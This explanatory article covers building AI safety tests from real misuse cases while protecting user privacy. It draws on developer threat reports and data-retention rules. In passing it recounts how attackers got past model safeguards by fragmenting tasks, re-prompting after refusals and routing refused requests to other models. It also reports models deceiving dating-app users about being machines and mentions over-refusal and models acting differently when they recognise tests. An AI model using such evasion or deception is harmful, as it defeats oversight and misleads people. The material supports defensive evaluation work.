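# Building AI safety tests from real misuse without exposing users, attacks or the tests

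## What does it mean to build a safety test from real misuse, and what can leak?

Large language models answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer them to the public but forbid uses such as fraud and weapons development. When a developer catches a user breaking these rules, it has a record of a real attacker's requests and the model's responses, and it can turn that record into a test for its next model.

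The record of misuse may contain somebody's private conversation or a method that another attacker could copy. The test itself can also leak into the next model's training data. The model may then learn the answers and get a good score that means very little.

### How developers protect a released model

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model for a harmful purpose that the developer forbids. A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits misuse, and developers use several kinds together.

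The innermost safeguard is the model's own training. Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, explains that the company moved away from a flat choice between helping and refusing because it works badly when a user hides the purpose of a request, or when the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. OpenAI now trains its models to give the most helpful answer that its safety rules allow, and judges the answer more than the user's guessed intent. Either kind of training can fail when someone uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

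Classifiers are models, separate from the main model, that label requests or responses as harmful or acceptable. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic runs several at once, each checking for one type of harm during the conversation. If a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply.

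Monitoring looks for misuse over a longer period. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then reviews the summaries for each account, which can reveal behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate. As a last resort, it bans the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. That is not a count of dangerous people, since Anthropic also acts against accounts that break its commercial terms or its limits on where it offers service.

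None of these layers is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by independent experts, notes that users can sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. This is the case for "defence-in-depth", in which an attacker has to beat several safeguards at once. The report also finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use these systems in practice.

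### What a safety test consists of

A test case is an input, its setting and a rule for judging the model's response. The setting can include earlier messages, instructions from the company that runs the service, or tools the model may use. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, applies the rule.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives a simple example. Institute staff and government partners wrote queries seeking technical help with crime. Some were openly harmful, while others could also serve an honest purpose. Staff expanded the set by rewording and repeating the queries, then ran it on a variety of models. A grading model classified each response as substantial help, insubstantial help, or refusal. A high share of substantial help would suggest weak refusal training. The Institute acknowledges that the test covers only text, measures only whether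 the model complies, and gives each query only one attempt.

The judging rule can be wrong even when the inputs are good. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, the model scored 0.868 on hateful content. OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate text containing forbidden material, but translating such text does not break its rules. Developers also need to count refusals of harmless requests, called over-refusals, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test of harmful requests. OpenAI measures over-refusal alongside the harmful cases.

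It also matters which part of the system the test covers. OpenAI runs its tests for forbidden content on the model without the surrounding safeguards, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A low score therefore does not show that an attacker would have got through to the public product, and the tests do not measure how well the classifiers or the monitoring work.

### Why invented prompts are not enough

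People who write test prompts have to guess how criminals write. The Institute plans to study usage data with developers and law enforcement to learn what criminal prompts look like, which suggests that test writers have relied heavily on guesswork. Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that two widely used public test sets rely on openly incriminating wording that real attackers rarely use, which makes models look safer than they are. Both sets also contain repetitive requests. In AdvBench, over 45% of the 520 requests are nearly identical to another request in the set, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the other.

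Their claim about real attackers rests more on argument than on observed traffic, and the published cases are more mixed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's blunt requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently once the operator split the work into fragments over later, smaller sessions. Blunt prompts are therefore realistic enough to include in a test, but a test that contains only blunt prompts measures the part of the defence that already works.

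Invented prompts tend to miss misuse that has no single incriminating moment. Anthropic describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to procure goods with both military and civilian uses, through requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers that the company says looked "individually mundane". In another case, a studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played the matches, under instructions never to admit that it was a machine. More than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people within two weeks. The operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the money-making.

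Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that attackers often spread misuse over queries that look harmless individually, so a detector has to look across conversations. Tests can also miss unsafe behavior that appears late in a long conversation. According to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), multi-turn tests commonly stop after three to ten turns, and a safe first answer does not reliably predict how the model behaves later.

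Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable, and it warns that they are not typical misuse. They show what invented tests can miss, but not how often it happens. A more practical reason to want fresh material is that old test sets become too easy. By August 2025, OpenAI's models scored close to perfectly on the company's standard test set.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

Model misbehaviour is an undesired act or output by the model, whether or not the user meant harm. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarising the expert review in *International AI safety report 2026*, similarly distinguishes malicious use of AI systems from malfunctions.

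Misuse and model misbehavior often occur together, as when a fraudster asks for a scam and the model writes it, but either can occur without the other. If a model lies to an honest user about which tools it used, it has misbehaved without anyone misusing it. A fraudster who has a model write a polite business email is misusing it, but the model has arguably behaved as it should if no sign of the fraud was visible to it.

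This matters because much of the best evidence on tests from real conversations concerns misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that users send to a released model. They kept the openings of earlier users' conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used those replies to forecast how often undesired behaviour would occur after release. They tracked 20 categories, some for forbidden content and some for acts such as deceiving the user about tool use, and their grader labelled only the last reply. The measurement does not cover who the user was or what the user was up to, so the fraudster's polite email would pass.

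The sets of difficult prompts that OpenAI reports at each release have a similar gap. Williams and colleagues describe them as production prompts that earlier led a model to misbehave, so there is no obvious way for them to include misuse in which every answer looked fine. OpenAI partly closed this gap by testing GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole conversation can. Misuse that runs across several accounts is even harder to capture, because no one conversation contains it.

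### What can leak

**Private information.** A misuse conversation often includes details about people other than the user. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators it links to Chinese security organs got Claude to write guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. A test that reused the transcript unchanged would contain the names of the people the misuse threatened. The usual safeguard is de-identification, which removes details that link a conversation to a person. Anthropic also describes conversations being reused without it. It accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude to produce training data, with the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people still in them. This is a company's claim about its competitors, and it concerns training rather than testing, but a developer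 that copies raw conversations into a test set exposes people in much the same way.

A test built from real misuse can leak a working attack. The most informative cases are those in which the safeguards failed, and the methods used in them work until the developer fixes the weakness. Anthropic withholds the biological agents and research techniques from its biology cases. Its report outlines how the dating apps got past app-store review but leaves the publishers' store identities off the public list of indicators. Anthropic sent those directly to Apple and Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 card also leaves out some of the protections against instructions that attackers hide in web pages and other material a model reads.

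The test itself can leak if its cases, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The best-known examples involve tests of ability, not safety. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI stops using a public set of programming tasks to measure progress at the frontier, partly because it worried about contamination, since the tasks came from public code, and partly because of faults in the tests. Contamination may be worse in a safety test, because the model could refuse the cases it has seen, and so appear safe, but still help with a close variant.

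### Where the protections conflict

De-identification removes names, firms, places and dates. These details can make a conversation realistic, and sometimes they are the only sign that anything is wrong. The problem is worst when misuse is spread across several accounts, because the evidence is the link between the accounts, and de-identification removes such links. A de-identified conversation may also read like a test, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognise one.

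Weakening the attack has a similar drawback. If the developer deletes the step that made a jailbreak work, the case becomes safe to share, but the developer can no longer use it to test whether the jailbreak would work on the next model.

Outsiders who can read a test's cases can check whether they are realistic and whether the judging rule is fair. A reader with only the score could not have found the translation error that OpenAI found in its own results. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and OpenAI cautions that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because its rules, graders and data change. Publishing the test would help with all of these problems, but it would also give the cases to attackers and to anyone who gathers web pages as training data.

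One compromise is to publish part of a test and keep the rest private. The AI Security Institute published AgentHarm, which tests whether models refuse harmful tasks when they act through tools, but it keeps some further tasks private for its own checks before a model's release. A developer can also let only approved people or organizations see or run a set. Restricted access reduces all three leaks at once, but everyone without access has to take the result on trust. That includes the users whose conversations are in the set, who cannot see how well the developer removed their details.

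### A fictional case of invoice fraud

Four new accounts open on a developer's chatbot in the same week. The first asks for an invoice layout for a timber merchant. The second asks for a polite letter telling customers that a supplier has changed banks. The third asks how a mid-sized company usually approves an invoice before paying it, and the fourth asks for help sorting a list of building firms by supplier. The model answers all four. No single request or answer breaks the developer's rules, and honest businesses ask for the same things every day.

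One group controls the four accounts and pays for them with the same card. The group combines the answers and sends false invoices in a real timber merchant's name to eleven of the merchant's customers. Two of them pay. The conversations contain the merchant's name, the name and email address of a bookkeeper at one of the customers, and the number of the bank account that received the money. Three weeks later, a bank tracing the payments notices the card, sees that it paid for four chatbot subscriptions, and tells the developer.

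## How do developers find misuse, and what do their reports reveal?

In the invoice case, the developer's own systems had little evidence of the fraud, and the developer learned of it from a bank. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators work, leads come from automated detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. They ban the accounts, pass their findings to the teams that build safeguards, and share some findings outside the company.

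### From a signal to a case

An automated signal as small as one blocked request can lead investigators to activity that the request itself does not show. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier for biological risks blocked every exchange in which a user sought help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The safeguard had worked in a narrow sense, but investigators looked further because the application named a military research institute. They found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States, and its developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

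Other cases start with a tip from outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Most of the text looked like the work of a local journalist, so a classifier would have had difficulty flagging it from the text alone. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform led Anthropic to a Kenyan user who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and make them look spontaneous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a tip from Meta that exposed a probably Russian account used to write articles about African politics.

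Anthropic also looks for misuse without waiting for a complaint. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone has to read enough of this material to tell the ordinary projects from the worrying ones, which is one reason the privacy rules for reading conversations matter.

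Investigators then try to link accounts. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account because the sites shared hosting and had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake news for livestreams rotated through 29 accounts. In its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI linked accounts by their behaviour on the social network X. One group of X accounts was spreading false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data. None of those posts appeared to contain text from OpenAI's models, but the accounts kept reposting a second group's posts that did. OpenAI judged that the two groups were probably one network, but it could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

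An account does not reliably represent one person. One account that had Claude draft a grant application for poxvirus research belonged to a reseller, which relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Conversely, Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian group that used Claude to build software for attack drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. A developer that treated every conversation from a banned account as misuse would fill its test with harmless requests and reward the next model for refusing them.

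A ban cuts off access to only one company's model, often only briefly. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a national phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system runs on the customer's own machines with a local model, so the ban could not affect it. Refusals can have a similar limit. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later returned with status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. A test would score that refusal as a success, which is correct as a judgment of the model alone.

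### What the companies publish

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, in which a rival trains its model on Claude's outputs without permission. The report has nine influence cases, six weapons cases, five biological cases and one scams and fraud case, but these counts don't measure how common each kind of misuse is.

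The cyber cases are the most useful for designing tests. In most of them, Claude carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. One espionage group had agents check its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. A test that reproduces such a case needs tools, a target system and many steps, whereas the influence cases mostly involve writing and rewriting text. The influence operations also show that a large amount of model output can have little visible effect. One French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

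OpenAI's February report has seven case studies: two scam operations, one probable Chinese attempt to cultivate American officials and policy analysts, and four covert influence operations. For most cases it describes what the users asked the model to produce, and some of the requests are ordinary. Scammers posing as lawyers who could recover lost money mostly asked the model to translate their messages to and from victims. A test writer who had to guess how this fraud worked would probably have asked a model to write the scam.

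The June report covers only two groups of accounts, both probably from China. One group spread complaints that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of six categories for how far an influence operation spreads. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. When a user asked for a concept for a system to monitor online opinion, it gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI does not say how it would have graded that answer, which could count as safe or unsafe depending on the judging rule.

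OpenAI has kept publishing reports since then. In August it reported banning accounts used by scammers in the Cambodian city of Poipet and blocking new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Later that month it announced bans on Russian accounts that had promoted a dubious think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). In an October case involving a fake research centre in Latin America, the ChatGPT conversations held only part of the deception. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees produced much of the centre's published material themselves, apparently without knowing that they worked for a Russian operation.

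Google publishes a similar series, with editions in February, May, September and November 2026. The latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, covers misuse of Google's model Gemini and of other companies' tools, and describes attackers moving from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents. The May edition drew on Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's security business, which helps organizations after a break-in. Unlike a company that relies on its own model's traffic, Google can therefore also see attacks from the victim's side. But evidence from a break-in may show that an attacker used AI without showing what the attacker typed, which makes it less useful for building tests.

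### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer than the case studies to showing which kinds of misuse are common. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics, the catalogue's broader categories.

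Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware, and 84.4% used it to help evade defences in some way. Far fewer used it inside a network they had already broken into. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) sought help with lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Guru and colleagues add up three components: the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. With addition, a user who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

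The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also point to more requests that users make once inside a network, but those increases are modest. Searches for accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the percentages cannot establish that because they come from a sample the researchers chose for having enough detail to analyse.

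The most important finding for tests is that an espionage campaign Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, even though several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model chain the stages of an attack together and decide what to do next. A test with one request per technique would have given this campaign a middling score. Technical skill was also a weak guide to risk, since its correlation with the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match.

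Lateral movement was the strongest single marker of a high-risk account, with an average score of 56.4 against 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which gives the most weight to the same activities. The study also has no comparison group, because all 832 accounts belonged to people Anthropic had already decided to ban. Professional security testers use many of the same techniques with permission. The study can suggest what harmful test cases should contain, but a developer would need other data to find out how many honest users a new detector would flag by mistake.

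### Whose misuse goes unseen

A case of misuse reaches a published report only if the developer has access to the conversation, something draws attention to it, an investigator makes sense of it, and somebody finds it worth publishing. Each of these conditions makes some kinds of misuse more likely to be reported than others.

Investigators lack access to conversations more often than one might expect. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will not keep their conversations, usually for good privacy reasons, and the virologists' platform used such a service to hide its content. Stolen access keys can also hide misuse. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran a campaign for a month on keys stolen from paying customers. The campaign's traffic was mixed with the owners' own, so an investigator looking at the account would have seen a legitimate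 business.

The way companies detect misuse also affects which cases they report. Anthropic describes two researchers whose work on toxins could lead to medicines or to weapons. Its biological classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from countries where it does not offer service. Someone doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule and might never have come to the investigators' attention. This may partly explain why so many published cases come from China, Russia and Iran, though the companies also have obvious reasons to look hardest there.

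Careless users are easier to identify. Iranian propagandists hid their location behind foreign phone numbers and private networks, then repeatedly told Claude where they worked. OpenAI found people in a Cambodian scam centre who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Other scammers are presumably more discreet, and so harder to identify.

The bias that worries me most for test-building would be easy to overlook: people move to the models with the weakest safeguards.

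A researcher planning risky bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, using only models from Anthropic's weakest class because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos models. This may be because the safeguards on those models work, because determined users avoid them, or because Anthropic missed something. Whatever the reason, a developer that builds tests from the misuse it has observed will mostly be testing its next model against requests people made to older, weaker ones.

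Misuse is even harder to reconstruct when it involves several companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for its artificial matches, another company's small model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image model for the pictures. The virologists' platform split the work by risk, sending Claude the requests it would accept and the competitor those Claude would refuse, so a test built from either company's records alone would misrepresent the project. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies but does not mention a joint test.

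Companies also can't see how an operation uses a model's output outside the chat. OpenAI's main evidence about the Indonesian dating scam was what the scammers typed. Their messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

A random sample of stored conversations would avoid some of these biases because it would not depend on a detector or a tip. It would still miss conversations the developer does not keep. Rare misuse, such as weapons work, might not appear in the sample, so developers would probably need both a random sample and the investigators' cases.

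### Reported fixes and missing test results

Some companies describe changes to their safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and extended its probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity. It was also developing signals to detect attacks that an agent carries out over many steps. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some prohibited cyber requests as they arrive, and it runs a verification programme so that professional defenders can keep working. The September report also describes new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. Google (2026) said briefly in February that it had strengthened its Gemini models against misuse. OpenAI's June report mentions bans and refusals but no change to a safeguard.

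Many of the fixes target a particular group. After several influence operations, Anthropic built automated detections based on the groups' behaviour so that it could recognise the same people if they came back. This is sensible, but it does not make the model less likely to help a different group with the same plan. In the invoice case, the developer could block the payment card that linked the four accounts, but another gang with a different card would still get the same four answers.

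A more promising case for a test is the Chinese police work described earlier, in which Claude produced guidance for controlling ten named citizens. Claude had first refused a related request, but the user got past the refusal by prompting again. In a linked case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard blocked it. Anthropic says it is using these findings in new safeguards and in training. It does not say whether it turned the exchange into a test case, or whether a later model keeps refusing when the user tries again.

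In response to the weapons cases, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, built evaluations of tasks such as locating people from fragmentary information and engineering drones to hit a moving target. These evaluations measure what a model can do, and Anthropic reports that models are steadily improving at them. Higher scores mean more risk unless safeguards also improve, and the report gives no figures for how often the new weapons classifiers catch such requests or block harmless engineering.

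Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's June report connects a case to a test result for a later model. Some of this omission may be justified, since a detailed list of passes and failures could help attackers, and people disagree about how much technical detail to publish. But a developer could publish how many cases it turned into tests, and what share of those tests the next model passed, without publishing any prompts.

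For now, some of the better evidence that a safeguard worked comes from the people it hindered. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cyber skills to train its own model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt, and that its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

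## What do privacy rules allow developers to do with users' conversations?

The bank in the invoice case contacted the developer three weeks after the payments. By then the developer may have had only days left to look at the four conversations, because AI companies often delete this kind of data after 30 days. If a zero-retention agreement had covered the accounts, under which the developer stores no prompts or answers, it might have had nothing to look at. Even when a developer is allowed to store a conversation, it may not be allowed to have staff read it, or it may be allowed to have staff read it but not to train a model on it.

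### What the companies keep and use

The rules differ mainly between consumers and businesses. For OpenAI, the table below draws on the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance* for consumers and *Your data* for software developers. For Anthropic, it draws on the company's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses. The Google column gives the terms Google published in 2025.

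| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (2025 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on them if the user's settings allow it, keeping a de-identified copy for up to 5 years | May train on them, and reviewers may read them, unless the user turns off saved activity |
| Business use through the API | No training by default; abuse logs kept for up to 30 days | No training without permission; deletion within 30 days | No training on the paid service; 55 days of storage to detect abuse |
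| Zero retention | No content kept, except images that may show child sexual abuse | No content kept, except flagged conversations and where the law requires it | Available by arrangement on Google's cloud |
| Flagged conversations | May keep them longer to prevent harm | Text kept for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 | Authorised staff may read them |

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user opted in. In September 2025, it switched to the current system, in which users have to opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

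The rules for flagged conversations matter most for building tests, because they can override a user's choice to opt out. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use a flagged consumer chat to improve its detection of misuse and to train models for its safeguards team. The privacy policy it introduced in July 2026, as reproduced by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, also lets it use flagged chats to "advance AI safety research", even if the user opted out. Either wording seems to allow Anthropic to build a test case from a flagged chat.

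A flag indicates only suspected misuse, and is usually automated. If a classifier flags a novelist's chat about poisons, opting out no longer protects that chat, and Anthropic may keep the text for two years.

Feedback also overrides the opt-out. If a user clicks the thumbs-down button on an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, and Anthropic keeps the data for five years. These conversations are a useful source of examples of model misbehaviour, since people complain about bad answers. They are probably a poor source of examples of misuse, because a fraudster has little reason to report that the model helped.

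### The 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a standard option on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic requires prompts and answers from these models to be stored for at least 30 days, even when customers use them through another company's cloud. Anthropic holds the data from its own service, but data from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays with the cloud provider. Older models remain available under existing zero-retention agreements.

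Anthropic stores conversations with its Covered Models because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a system that deletes each request immediately cannot detect the pattern. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also limits access to the stored conversations. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

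It is less clear whether Anthropic may build tests from this data. In a forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, posted by lebovic, a commenter quotes the company as promising not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety. The promise appears to allow safety tests, but it would apply if Anthropic later trained a model on the test cases the model had failed.

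The rule has already loosened. Eligible business customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention in their internal applications while Anthropic introduces a replacement it announced in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a bank, for example, can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or work on a cyberattack, and send any warning to the bank, whose staff investigate.

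OpenAI is developing a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing "Private Safety Processing" with early customers in August. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, and OpenAI receives a narrow signal about the type of activity, without the prompts or answers.

These systems should detect more than a filter that checks each request separately. They are much less helpful for building tests, because the developer learns that something happened but doesn't get the conversation. The developer would have to ask the customer for it, and a customer such as a bank may not want to hand over a record of how somebody abused its account.

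OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must tell the customer in writing first. It may then keep and read conversations that its classifiers flag. The notice seems fair to an honest business with a dishonest user, but it would also warn a customer who was the attacker.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, and the UK has a very similar law. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires companies to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends on its connection to the original purpose, what people would reasonably expect, how the new use could affect them, how sensitive the data is, and whether the company has protected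 it.

The company also needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but few people would consent to having their fraud attempts studied. Developers rely largely on "legitimate interests" instead. To use this basis, a developer must have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and judge that people's rights do not outweigh it. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, said that building an AI system to detect fraud is an example of an interest that could qualify.

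The developer will find it harder to show that it needs the data. If it could test its next model just as well with an invented invoice fraud, it would struggle to justify using the real one. The evidence that invented prompts miss real misuse therefore matters legally as well as scientifically. It helps justify using real cases where they add something, but does little to justify keeping every flagged chat in case it proves useful.

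The GDPR has no category for AI safety, so it does not settle whether safety work is a separate purpose from training. Anthropic's privacy policy partly separates them by listing abuse prevention, research other than model training, and training as different purposes, each with its own legal bases. There is a good argument for this separation, since a bank may keep records of suspected fraud by a customer who has refused marketing, and most people would not think the refusal should also cover those records.

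The argument is weaker when the same work also improves the product. Training Claude to refuse a scam makes it safer, but it also changes the model that Anthropic sells, and "AI safety research" could cover a great deal. Testing a model on conversations is easier to defend than training it on them, because testing does not change the model, the model cannot later repeat the text to a stranger, and the developer can delete the case. This distinction no longer holds if the developer later trains the model on the test.

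Business customers normally decide what their data is used for, and the developer must follow their instructions. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* therefore excludes content from the API, the service through which other companies build on its models, and leaves it to the customer's contract. A developer would generally need that contract to allow it to make test cases from this content.

Misuse conversations are also more sensitive than most. The GDPR restricts the use of data about criminal offences, and the UK's privacy regulator applies this to allegations as well as convictions. A file labelled "invoice fraud, user 3" is such an allegation. A bookkeeper mentioned in the same conversation has rights too, despite never having agreed to the developer's terms, and probably does not know that the file exists.

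People can ask a company to delete their data, with exceptions that include legal claims and some research. Deletion has limited effect once training has begun. Anthropic, for example, removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days and leaves it out of future training, but the chat stays in models already trained and in training runs under way. Removing a user's data from a test set is easier than removing it from a trained model, provided the developer still knows which case came from whom. De-identification makes the test set safer, but it can also leave the developer unable to find a particular user's case.

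Deletions also affect the scores. If users withdraw 30 cases from a set of 500, the developer has to run the old model again on the remaining 470 to compare it fairly with a new one.

### Removing identifiers and summarising conversations

The simplest protection is de-identification. Williams and colleagues automatically de-identified ChatGPT conversations before using them in their study. OpenAI has also released a model that finds and masks personal details in text, as described in *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing*.

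Conversations can still identify someone after names are removed. For example, a message could identify its writer by mentioning that they are the only vet in a small town and are suing a former business partner. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models infer where Reddit users lived, what they earned and other details from their posts. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and models could still infer some of these details after the posts had been run through an anonymising tool.

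Under the GDPR, data remains personal if the company can link it back to the user, and Anthropic's policy allows this for flagged conversations when the company needs to act against an account. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board, that such data is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the user. A developer could therefore have stricter duties over a test set than the institute it shares the set with.

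How much removing details weakens the test depends on which details the test relies on. If the developer replaces every company in the invoice case with the same blank, a model can no longer detect that the bank account does not belong to the timber merchant. Consistent false names preserve more of the case, but the person choosing them must first understand the fraud.

Another approach is to avoid reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, December 2024) describes the best-known system of this kind. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones, and has Claude write a title and description for each group. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude then removes descriptions that could still identify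 somebody. Analysts see a map of topics instead of the chats.

Clio is useful for finding misuse that is hard to see in a single conversation. For example, it revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern was obvious across the accounts, even though no individual conversation looked like a violation.

Later systems applied the idea to other questions. Anthropic used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used models to classify messages so that no researcher had to read them. Anthropic's account-level monitoring is closer to what an investigator needs.

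A summary can still identify people if the group is small or its topic is unusual, and a minimum group size can hide misuse by a single person. Summaries also lose the wording, which is a bigger problem for tests. A test writer who reads "Users request letters about changed bank details" learns what to look for, but not how a fraudster phrased the request or what the fraudster tried after the model refused. With a system like Clio, the developer usually gets only an idea for a test and has to write the test.

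### Differential privacy and synthetic rewriting

Clio's protections rely on instructions, thresholds and checks, which may fail in ways nobody expects. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds randomness to an analysis so that the result is almost as likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Formally, a procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S:

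Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

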